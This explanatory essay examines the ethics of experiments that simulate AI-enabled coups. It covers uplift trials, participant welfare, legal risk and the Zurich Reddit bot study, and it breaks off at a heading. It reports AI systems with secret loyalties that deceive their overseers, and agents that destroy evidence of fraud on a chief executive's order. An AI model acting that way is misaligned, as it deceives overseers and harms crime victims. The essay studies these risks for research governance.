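# The ethics and dual-use risks of experiments that simulate power grabs with AI

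## What these experiments are and why they are proposed

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain or keep control over others by illegitimate means, such as a coup. Some researchers in AI governance argue that advanced AI could make power grabs easier, and that societies should find out how much easier before someone tries. Researchers can study this by asking an AI system for help with a coup to see whether it refuses, by having AI agents act out a struggle inside a simulated government, or by having people plan a takeover, half of them with access to an AI system. Such experiments could show where a country's defences are weak, but they could also harm participants and produce plans that a real plotter could use. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens and security researchers who write attack code to test a defence face a similar problem. Research whose results can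 serve both protection and harm is usually called dual-use research.

### Why a power grab takes so many people

In a typical military coup, as Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes it in AXRP's episode *46* (2025), senior officers send troops to take important buildings and declare themselves in charge. The declaration becomes credible as people notice that the army is going along with it and nobody is really resisting. The plotters therefore need some soldiers to act and many others to stand aside. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, where they could keep other forces from intervening. But a few battalions is still a thousand people or more, and any of them could refuse, stall or warn someone. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, according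 to the paper, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

Keeping power also takes cooperation. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, distinguish two kinds of dependence. A head of state relies on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could mount a challenge, much as a chief executive relies on a board. Both leaders also rely on a far larger number of ordinary people, whose labour and service in the army or civil service give them some leverage. Loyal AI systems could take over the coalition's work, and wide automation could make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, uses the term "coalition substitution" for the replacement of soldiers, officials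 and judges who might have objected.

Some of this has arguably already happened in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a population, which means a regime needs fewer people willing to do it.

The argument depends on AI systems obeying. An AI soldier that refused to fire on a crowd would check its commander much as a human soldier does. Anthropic draws this comparison in the constitution it wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that the military uses, where the comparison would matter most. Forethought, which does not assume blind obedience either, expects developers to face pressure to build systems that follow the law. It worries that leaders will push against this, with more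 success in a war or an emergency, and that nobody will have settled what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

### Three risk factors, and the likeliest plotters

Forethought names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

In singular loyalty, an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. This might happen because a head of state insisted on it as commander-in-chief and the designers never decided whether his orders or the law came first.

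An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The main concern in an April 2025 paper is how such a loyalty could spread. In its example, a chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation builds it into its successors, and an army eventually buys the resulting systems. According to the paper, it would have been very difficult at the time to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, and methods of detection might improve as fast as methods of concealment.

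Exclusive access means that a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else for tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If everyone had the same tools, rivals could keep each other in check. The paper predicts that access will narrow because fewer organisations will be able to afford the most advanced systems, and because AI will replace many of the researchers who work with them. The three factors also reinforce each other. For instance, a head of state with a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army.

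On this account, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They start with authority, machines or both, which makes them a greater concern than a lone outsider with a chatbot.

All this concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, which the authors placed far beyond the systems of April 2025. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy wrote that hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly come within five years, but conceded that nobody has detailed forecasts. The case for experiments starts from the fact that the theory is well developed but few measurements exist. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) call the work on people who use AI to seek power "largely theoretical".

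No single experiment could test the whole theory. Having people plan a takeover with and without AI would provide evidence about only the planning part of exclusive access. We would learn little about singular loyalty, where the question is whether machines carry out an unlawful order, and almost nothing about secret loyalty, where the question is whether an auditor could find it.

### Four kinds of study

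The cheapest kind of experiment is a benchmark of what models refuse. Researchers write a fixed set of requests, send them to many models and count how often each one helps. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) has 585 prompts in seven categories, including censorship, surveillance and political manipulation. Many of the prompts are based on documented history from 34 countries. On political manipulation, an automated grader found harmful help in about 49% of the answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and in none of those from Claude Sonnet 4. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) similarly uses seven categories of prompt to test whether models help with the components of state surveillance. PowerBench tests requests to take power from someone else.

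Refusal benchmarks have two large gaps. First, Pandey and colleagues deliberately excluded requests that could be either innocent or malicious. This makes the grading cleaner, but it leaves out requests that a constitutional lawyer and a plotter may well both make, such as questions about emergency powers. Second, the refusal rate of a public model hardly matters for the most likely plotters. According to Forethought, employees of AI companies can already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. A chief executive or a head of state could probably demand one.

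In an agent-only simulation, AI agents carry out the whole operation with no human participants. The closest published examples do not simulate a coup. In one, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. Software called the Game Master passed messages between them and determined the results of their actions. A separate model then scored the transcripts for corruption against a rubric. The researchers ran the simulation under communist, socialist and federal systems of government.

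*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a smaller test that is closer to singular loyalty. A chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence, an order that a human accomplice might balk at. Some agents refused or tried to get help for the victim. Others recognised the crime in their reasoning and destroyed the evidence anyway.

Agent-only simulations put no participant at risk, and a team can repeat them thousands of times, but their weak point is realism. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame about NATO and the Arctic, the organisers treated it as an open question whether an AI-played adversary would behave in ways that experts recognised. That game was about a conflict between states, so it could be compared with decades of military wargames, but there is less to compare a simulated coup with.

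Planning exercises use human players, and the best-known recent example is the Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* (2024), a set of five tabletop exercises held in May and June 2024. The scenarios imagined that an authoritarian candidate had won the US presidency, and their antidemocratic actions were drawn from Donald Trump's public statements about a second term. The organisers said they were not predicting the election or advising anyone how to vote. The 175 participants were Republicans, Democrats and independents, among them former governors, cabinet members and retired generals. One participant recalls in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the players on the president's side opened each round by announcing their goals and intended steps, so some participants were in effect planning abuses of power. The Brennan Center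 concluded that an authoritarian who controls the executive branch and cares little for the law has a structural advantage over anyone who tries to restrain him lawfully.

More often, organisers ask people to plan only the defence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for example, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can reveal a good deal about how officials might react, but not how much AI would help an attacker, since nobody runs the same attack without AI.

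A human uplift study supplies that comparison by measuring how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers mostly use "uplift" for capabilities that create risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any gain in output. The paper avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it specifies neither the design nor the quantity measured.

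Researchers have run human uplift studies in other fields, mainly biology, and found them difficult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested volunteers on a protocol for proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and found that the protocol was not sensitive enough as a test. It concludes that such studies should describe in detail how people use the AI system and where they succeed or get stuck, rather than aim for formal hypothesis tests.

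To study power grabs, researchers have built benchmarks, run agent-only simulations of related wrongdoing such as corruption, and held planning exercises without AI assistance. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published human uplift study in which people planned a coup. This is limited evidence that none has been run, because a government or company would have good reason to keep such a study secret. General proposals for measuring harmful uplift usually use biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples. None of the twelve priority areas in Longview Philanthropy's call is a coup-planning trial.

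### How to measure uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the fullest of the general proposals in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They find that studies of harmful uplift are scarce, and that many have too few participants or lack a proper control condition. They recommend that studies have at least three conditions.

- People alone do the task with the ordinary tools they would have anyway, such as web search. Without those tools, the AI system would get credit for things that anyone could look up.
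- AI alone does the same task. This shows whether people with AI are contributing something or merely passing on the model's answer.
- People with AI do the task together, through the kind of interface they would use in real life.

The main measure is the uplift ratio: the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone.

U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

A ratio of 1.0 means that AI made no difference, and 5.0 means that people did five times as well with it. If people alone score zero and people with AI succeed, the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign, because people can now do something harmful that they could not do at all without AI. They also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. A synergy ratio above 1.0 means that people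 with AI did better than either did alone.

Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers build a real weapon, so one recommendation is to use a proxy task, a harmless substitute thought to need the same abilities. The recommendation comes with the caveat that results on a proxy do not always carry over to the real task. Writing a plan for a coup is an awkward proxy for carrying one out, because the plan itself may be the dangerous part.

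### An invented trial

In a hypothetical trial, 120 people in 40 teams of three plan how an unelected president of a fictional country could stay in office. Half of the teams work with an AI model whose developer has removed its refusals, and the other half have only web search. Experts then score every plan against a rubric. As far as is publicly known, nobody has run this trial, and all the numbers below are made up.

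The experiment includes a model without refusals because the people most likely to attempt a power grab might be able to obtain one. If they could, a trial with only the public version would not measure the help they could get from AI.

Suppose the web-search teams average 30 points out of 100 and the AI teams average 45. The uplift ratio is 45/30 = 1.5, meaning the plans score 50% higher with AI. Suppose the researchers also give the assignment to the model alone, which requires no extra participants, and its plans average 50. The synergy ratio is then 45/50 = 0.9. The teams did much better with the model than with web search, but slightly worse than the model alone, so the uplift ratio of 1.5 is not evidence of skilled teamwork.

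These numbers depend on how the rubric awards points. Vaccaro and colleagues count it as a strength that the ratio has no units, so that researchers can compare it across tasks, quality scores included, but this seems too optimistic for a rubric. If every team gets 10 points just for handing in a complete plan, and the researchers leave those points out, the averages become 20 and 35 and the ratio rises to 1.75, although no plan has changed. A baseline of 30 out of 100 also limits the ratio to 3.3, below the 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about.

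Sample size is also a problem. The members of a team work together, so the trial yields 40 results, not 120. Vaccaro and colleagues want a study to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, at the conventional 5% significance level. If scores within each half have a standard deviation of 15 points, twenty teams per half would meet that standard only if the true gap were about 17 or 18 points. The 15-point gap in the example falls a little short. Adding teams would fix this, but it would also mean more people planning a takeover and more plans on file. Even with more teams, the experts would be judging documents, so the trial would not show whether a plan would have worked.

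At most universities, such a trial would first go to an ethics committee, which must approve research on human participants (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). The committee would have to ask how working seriously to keep an illegitimate ruler in office would affect the 120 participants, and whether they can consent in advance without knowing how it will feel. It would also have to consider bystanders, who are affected without agreeing to take part, such as citizens of a real country who may notice that the fictional one closely resembles theirs.

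At the end of the trial, the researchers hold 40 plans, records of what the model advised, and a rubric that spells out what experts think makes a plan good. Some of this could amount to a playbook that someone could follow or adapt to carry out the operation studied. How much that matters depends partly on how easily a would-be plotter could get the same information without the study. Whether the knowledge justifies the risk depends on what researchers could have learned from a safer design. Longview Philanthropy already tells applicants to consider how others could misuse their outputs. It is less clear whether a committee whose job is to protect participants can weigh a danger to everybody else, or who should decide what the researchers publish. The sponsor, the body that commissions or runs the study, would normally keep the full results. For a trial like this one, the obvious sponsors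 are governments and AI companies, and Forethought lists their leaders among the most likely plotters.

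## Asking people to plan a harmful operation

The 120 people in the invented trial would spend hours working out how to keep an illegitimate ruler in office, which could harm them. Some might feel distressed or guilty, and some would leave with new abilities. Police might take an interest in what they wrote, and so might journalists if the plans leaked. These harms need different remedies, because a good conversation at the end of the day may ease someone's guilt but wouldn't help a person named on a leaked plan.

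### The obedience experiments

The best-known evidence on distress comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes 40 men who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man played a teacher, who had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer and raise the voltage each time. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and he soon stopped answering. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, the last of which included the words "You have no other choice."

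Twenty-six of the 40 men went all the way to 450 volts. Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1% would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously. Three of them lost control of their laughter, one so violently that the experimenter stopped the session.

The following year, the psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964) that participants have a right to expect some concern for their welfare. She thought the most lasting harm came from procedures that made people lose their dignity, self-esteem and trust in authority, and she wanted researchers to plan carefully how they would make amends. She also doubted that the results justified the distress. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she accepted that medical researchers must sometimes harm people because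 they can get results in no other way, but she did not expect social psychology to save lives as medical research does. She also saw few parallels between Milgram's laboratory and the Nazi death camps he hoped to explain.

Milgram replied that he had not set out to create stress, and that his findings disturbed people more than his methods did. He asked whether anyone would have complained if every teacher had stopped at the first sign of discomfort. He could also cite a follow-up questionnaire in which 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part and only about 1% regretted it, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook.

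His defence looks weaker now that historians have read his papers. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) cites a January 1961 research proposal, from before the main experiments, in which Milgram predicted "extreme tension" in some participants. About 600 people also went home without learning that the shocks were fake. Milgram worried that word would spread around New Haven, so his staff told these participants only that the machine's alarming labels were meant for small animals. One man later searched the obituaries for the learner. Another wrote that he had had a mild heart attack since taking part. A Yale professor who took part had warned Milgram about the lack of medical screening, but Milgram never introduced any.

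The 84% figure still has some value because it comes from the participants themselves. But a person can be glad to have taken part and still have slept badly for a month, and one per cent of several hundred people is several people.

### Burger's stopping rule

For decades, ethics committees discouraged researchers from repeating Milgram's experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, found a way to repeat part of it with 70 adults. He stopped every session at 150 volts, when participants first heard the learner protest. In the version he copied, 79% of the people who went past that point had continued to the end, so Burger could estimate how many of his own participants would have gone to 450 volts without putting them through it. Obedience was only slightly lower than in Milgram's day.

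Burger also had clinical psychologists interview the volunteers, and they turned away about 38% of them. According to HealthDay's *Researcher finds most will inflict pain on others if prodded*, Burger's team told participants at least three times that they could quit and keep their $50. In *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, the psychologist Arthur Miller welcomes the attention to ethics but suggests that some of the safeguards were excessive and impractical, and that nobody knows how much they helped.

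Researchers could also stop a coup-planning trial early. If a team's outline after two hours predicted the score of its finished plan, they could collect the outlines and end the session there. Participants would spend less time on the task and produce less dangerous documents. But Burger knew where to stop only because Milgram had already run the full experiment. Nobody has published equivalent data for coup plans, so someone would have to run at least a few full sessions first.

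### Guilt in a planning exercise

Planning a takeover of a fictional country should be less likely to cause acute distress than Milgram's procedure. Participants hear no screams, and they know that nobody is getting hurt. If the researchers act ethically, they also won't tell participants that they have no choice but to continue.

Baumrind's worry about self-esteem applies more directly, because participants might discover that they are good at planning a power grab or that they enjoyed it. Someone whose parents fled a military government may also remember the exercise long after a student who treated it as a strategy game has forgotten it. Participants may not be able to predict their own reactions, so a consent form warning that the work "may be upsetting" does little to inform them.

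Psychologists who study malevolent creativity, meaning original ideas intended to do harm, already ask volunteers for such ideas. In a typical task, people read about someone who has treated them unfairly and list ways to take revenge. Researchers then count the ideas and rate how original or damaging they are. These studies are a precedent for asking people to plan harm, but weak evidence about how planning it affects them, because the tasks are short, the grudges are personal, and the ratings don't measure how participants felt the next day. A team that spends two days planning a takeover might react quite differently, so researchers would need to ask its members how they feel, both at the end and some weeks later.

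### What earlier misuse studies asked of people

The closest precedent for the invented trial is probably a 2024 red-team study at RAND by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

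OpenAI's study of the same year asked 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students to work individually on written tasks covering the steps of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are outdated as measurements of AI because the models they tested are several generations old. They are still useful evidence that organisations have found people willing to do this sort of work.

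The largest study to put novices in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events. For eight weeks they worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, and half could use only the internet. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use in gene therapy, and it carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

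Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. When the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect. So few people finished that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show what people could do with those of October 2026.

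An outside ethics committee approved the protocol and its amendments. All participants gave written consent and completed safety training before they started. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts helped with the design and assessed the risks of publishing. Participants in both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. That is some evidence about strain, though a person can find a task easy and still feel guilty about it.

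Even participants in the control group learned laboratory skills during the trial, because everyone had access to the laboratory and eight weeks of practice. All participants started with two weeks or less of relevant laboratory experience. About 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet control group managed to grow human cells through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes.

A biology student may be delighted to have learned cell culture, but it is less clear that anyone would want to become good at planning a coup, or to explain to a future employer or security-vetting officer how they learned. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by the Los Alamos biologists who ran the proinsulin pilot study discussed earlier, advises researchers to pick a task that produces nothing hazardous even if participants get it wrong. Biologists can do this by using a harmless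 virus instead of a dangerous one. A planning exercise could be set in a fictional country, but much of what participants learned would still apply to a real one.

### When participants do not know what they are planning

Hong and colleagues gave their participants distinct tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A researcher studying coups could go further and hide the purpose of the tasks from participants. One team might write a staffing schedule for a ministry, another a public statement for a national emergency, and a third a memo on who may sign decrees. The researchers would assemble these documents into a plan, and only they would know what the plan was for.

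There is a reasonable case for dividing the planning among participants without telling them what it is for. They would not feel guilty while working, and none of them would go home with the whole plan. It may also be more realistic. After the failed 2016 coup in Turkey, some arrested soldiers said their officers had told them it was an exercise. A plotter with an AI system could divide the work among unsuspecting staff in much the same way. Researchers who want to know whether staff would notice cannot tell participants what to look for.

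The main objection is that participants would agree to one task and unknowingly perform another. Some people would refuse to help plan a coup, even a fictional one, but under this design they cannot refuse because they do not know that they are doing it. Ordinary blinding does not remove that choice, because a patient who does not know whether a pill is a placebo still knows that the trial is about the pill.

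The design also delays distress more than it prevents it. When Milgram's staff did tell people the truth, the news was good because the learner was unhurt. Here, people who thought they had spent a day on a dull staffing schedule would instead learn that it was part of a takeover, and that a researcher they trusted had arranged this. Baumrind's concern about trust in authority seems more serious here than in an open planning exercise.

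Another drawback of a full debriefing is that it shows participants how the pieces fit together, which the researchers had kept from them. A researcher might be tempted to say something vague instead. Milgram made a similar choice when he told 600 people a soothing half-truth to protect his experiment.

Debriefing can still correct false beliefs, give people a chance to be angry at the person responsible, and tell them whom to call if they feel worse later. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. When they do use deception, they must explain it by the time data collection ends and let participants withdraw their data. Withdrawal would mean little if the experts had already read the assembled plan, so the researchers should debrief everyone and wait for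 withdrawals before they put the pieces together. Even then, debriefing cannot restore participants' chance to make an informed decision before taking part.

One compromise is to ask people to agree to the deception. The consent form would state that the researchers are hiding the study's purpose, that the purpose concerns the misuse of AI in politics, and that some people would object to it. Anyone who minded could leave, but the people who stayed would be more suspicious than ordinary employees, so the study would probably overestimate how often real staff would notice something wrong.

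The invented trial does not need deception. It measures how good a plan people can write with AI, and they can write one while knowing what it is. Deception is easier to defend in a study of unwitting accomplices, because the researchers are studying people who don't know what they are helping with. Even there, the researchers should first try the version in which people agree to be deceived.

### Whom to recruit

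Researchers cannot openly recruit people who are plotting a power grab. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed, seven of which concerned misuse, recruited participants mostly by convenience. The experts explained that studies of malicious actors have to use students, professionals or specialists instead, and that these people have different motives and constraints. Professionals can also be too expensive, so one expert studied legal work with law students rather than practising lawyers.

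Biologists can argue that students resemble one kind of attacker. Hong and colleagues studied whether AI could help novices, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. This made the participants suitable for the question and also less dangerous. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a coup study, because a second-year politics student has little in common with the most likely plotters. She does not know which orders a colonel would question or which official controls the payroll. If AI doubled her score, it might only have taught her what a real plotter already knows.

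Former officers and officials would give a more realistic answer, but involving them makes each of the harms worse. They could accidentally reveal how real institutions work, for instance by basing the fictional defence ministry on the one where they served, and secrecy laws may bind them for life. They also stand to gain more from the exercise than students do, because they may already have the contacts and authority needed to carry out a plan. Being publicly identified would do them more harm than it would do students.

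Serving officers are an even worse choice. A commander who asks for volunteers puts pressure on officers to take part, and a participant who later gets a sensitive post will have spent two days practising how to abuse it. Milder pressure is also possible outside the military. The ten participants in the Los Alamos pilot worked for the laboratory that ran the study, and students may feel unable to refuse a professor.

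Researchers could sensibly begin with people who have relevant training but no inside access, such as graduate students in law, politics and public administration from outside the researchers' own departments. If AI gives these students no advantage, it might still give insiders one. But a large effect would at least be a reason to consider including a few retired officials. The officials could also help without planning anything, for example by telling the researchers which parts of the students' plans they already knew.

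### Screening

Burger's psychologists screened for people whom the experiment might hurt. Screeners for a coup trial would also want to ask about personal experience of political violence, detention or exile before describing the task in detail. If screening leaves only calm people, the study will understate how upsetting the task is for people in general, and perhaps how many would refuse to do it.

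It is much harder to screen for bad intentions. An advertisement offering two days with an unrestricted AI model to plan a coup may attract someone who wants to stage one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 applicant in 1,000 has serious intentions, and that interviewers catch 80% of such people, which is generous, and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, they would flag about 50 innocent people and still have a 20% chance of missing the dangerous one. They would also have created a record of those innocent people as suspected of wanting to overthrow a government.

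Researchers can add protection by limiting what participants take home. In Hong's trial, people could use the AI models only on study devices and during study hours, and the network blocked email and messaging. The same rules in a planning trial would keep participants from copying the model's answers or contacting a real official to check a detail, though participants could still remember what they learned.

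### Pay and the right to stop

Milgram paid his participants $4.50 and told them that the money was theirs whatever happened. Russell argues that the payment probably still made them feel obliged to do as the experimenter asked. He counts it among the pressures that Milgram built into the procedure, along with the verbal prompts and the gradual rise in voltage.

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, promised that anyone who withdrew would keep what they had already earned, and added a bonus for finishing the protocol. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A bonus of this kind is hard to avoid in an eight-week trial, but it means that people who quit give up money.

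Researchers who study misuse will want to pay participants extra for good plans, because a bored student on a flat fee is less motivated than a real plotter. A prize for the best takeover plan would make the results more realistic, but it would also reward participants for ignoring their doubts. Working in teams of three adds to the pressure, because anyone who leaves spoils two teammates' chances of winning.

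People often don't use their right to stop. The Open University points out that 14 of Milgram's 40 participants quit after the experimenter pressed them to go on, but most did not. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found even higher obedience in 2015, although they used weaker shocks. Telling participants on a consent form that they may stop is therefore unlikely to be enough. The researchers could instead take each person aside every two hours and ask whether they want to continue, with full pay for the day either way. If the team also kept its chance of a bonus, people with moral objections could quit without costing their teammates money.

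### Legal exposure

Planning a fictional coup for a study should not normally amount to conspiracy. Under English law, conspirators must agree on a course of conduct that would be a crime if they carried it out as intended. In the United States, seditious conspiracy requires that two or more people conspire to overthrow the government by force or forcibly oppose it in certain other ways. Participants in a study agree to write a document and do not intend to act on it. A written protocol that states this would be useful evidence.

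The legal risk grows as the exercise gets closer to reality. If a team chose a real country, contacted a serving officer or kept working on the plan after the study had ended, a prosecutor could reasonably ask what its members had agreed to do. The researchers should forbid all three in the consent form and explain why.

Under section 58 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit a crime without agreeing to anything with anyone, by collecting or recording information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to help terrorists. The Act defines terrorism to include serious violence for a political cause, against foreign governments as well as the British one, so a detailed plan for a violent takeover might be covered. A general essay on why coups fail almost certainly would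 not be, because the courts require that the information would give a terrorist practical help.

Reasonable excuse is a defence, and in 2019 Parliament specified that it includes academic research and journalism. This should protect a university researcher and probably the participants. An AI company or a private evaluator would have to argue that its work counts as academic research or that it had another reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is 15 years, so this is a question to settle with a lawyer before recruiting participants.

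A defence also does not prevent an arrest. In 2008, police arrested a master's student at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research. They also arrested a member of staff he had sent it to. The police held the student for almost a week, released him without charge, and later paid him £20,000 to settle a claim. Parliament's clarification, which came a decade later, might have helped him. But a research assistant who hears this story may still prefer another topic, and the researchers who remain will not necessarily be the most careful.

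Russell reports that Milgram had participants sign a form releasing Yale from legal claims. A private note from 1961 shows that Milgram wanted the form for legal protection, although he told the public that the research was harmless. Participants in a coup trial need protection themselves. At a minimum, the sponsor should pay for legal advice and agree to defend anyone who gets into trouble for following the protocol.

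### Reputation and leaks

An exercise about political power can harm its participants even when they have done nothing wrong. In 2020 the Transition Integrity Project, a group of American academics and former officials, played through several versions of a disputed presidential election. In one of them John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, played Joe Biden and refused to concede. When the press reported this, some conservative commentators treated the exercise as evidence that Democrats were planning a coup, even though Podesta had been playing a role and the organisers had published their report themselves.

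A leak from an uplift trial would look worse, since the document would be a plan for a takeover with somebody's name on it. Hong's team gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for daily use. This works well for cell samples but less well for a 40-page plan by, say, a retired brigadier, who may be recognisable from his anecdotes and opinions. Chat logs are even harder to anonymise, because people tell AI systems about themselves.

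Researchers also cannot promise complete secrecy. Interviewers for an oral history project at Boston College told former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that their recordings would stay confidential until they died. From 2011, US authorities acting on a British request subpoenaed the recordings, and the courts ordered the college to hand over some of them. Researchers who do not keep a list linking names to plans cannot be forced to produce one, but without it they could not check on participants afterwards or remove the work of someone who withdrew. A reasonable compromise is to keep the list offline, apart from the plans, and destroy it after the last follow-up interview.

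### Changes to the invented trial

The trial can keep its fictional country and its open description of the task. Its 120 participants would be graduate students with no access to government systems, working on the researchers' computers. If screening excluded the same share of people as Burger's did, the researchers would have to interview about 195 people to fill the places.

The researchers should run a small pilot before enrolling everyone. A pilot with four teams would involve 12 people, whom the researchers could interview the next day and again a month later. If none of them reported lasting distress, that would be only modestly reassuring, because even if the true rate were 22%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 12 people. The researchers should therefore keep interviewing people during the main trial and decide in advance how many bad reactions would end it.

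Participants' right to stop also affects the statistics. In Hong's trial, 25 of the 153 people, about 16%, left early or missed too many sessions. If each member of a three-person team dropped out independently at that rate, only about 59% of teams would stay complete, or 23 or 24 out of 40. A two-day exercise should lose fewer people than an eight-week one, but the researchers would still have a reason to talk people out of leaving. They can mostly remove that reason by deciding beforehand to score whatever the remaining members hand in and to count every team in its assigned group. Hong and colleagues did something similar by counting people who left as not having completed the tasks.

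Safeguards should also cover the experts who score the plans. A participant sees one plan, while an expert who scores them all reads 40 and learns which ideas the other experts considered strongest. If these experts are former officers or officials, the trial gives the most complete set of plans to the people with the most relevant experience. They should go through the same screening and consent process as everyone else, and each should read only some of the plans.

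## Harm to people and systems outside the experiment

Unlike participants and expert scorers, bystanders never see a consent form or agree to take part, and the researchers may not know they exist. A simulated power grab can affect bystanders in two ways. The researchers may choose a real setting, for instance by testing an AI system's propaganda on a real online forum. Or they may build a fictional setting, and the AI agents inside it may start to act on real people and computers. In that case, anyone who owns, runs or relies on those computers is also a bystander.

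### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). Their bots posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

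The researchers did not tell the forum's users about the experiment, although the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments. They told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told everyone else in late April 2025.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance and called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it, Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported. According to an article by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, the moderators also said that the researchers had changed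 strategy partway through without going back to the committee.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, though it had warned the principal investigator. It then promised stricter reviews, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the moderators filed an ethics complaint and described the experiment as "psychological manipulation". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They had already sent the moderators a draft of their results, but they decided not to publish them.

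Nobody has shown that the bots did lasting harm to any particular user. But anyone who shared their own experience in reply to the bot posing as an assault survivor was confiding in a machine that researchers controlled. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that study participants are providing a service, so researchers must inform them even of low risks.

The experiment also did considerable harm to the forum for a result that never went through peer review. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using downloaded posts from the forum, without deceiving any of its members.

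Researchers who study power grabs might want to know whether AI-written posts could discourage people from protesting against an unlawful government. Testing this on a real forum would be worse than the Zurich experiment, because some readers might act on what they read. The researchers could not debrief every reader, since most people who read a forum never post on it.

### Tests that reached real people in 2026

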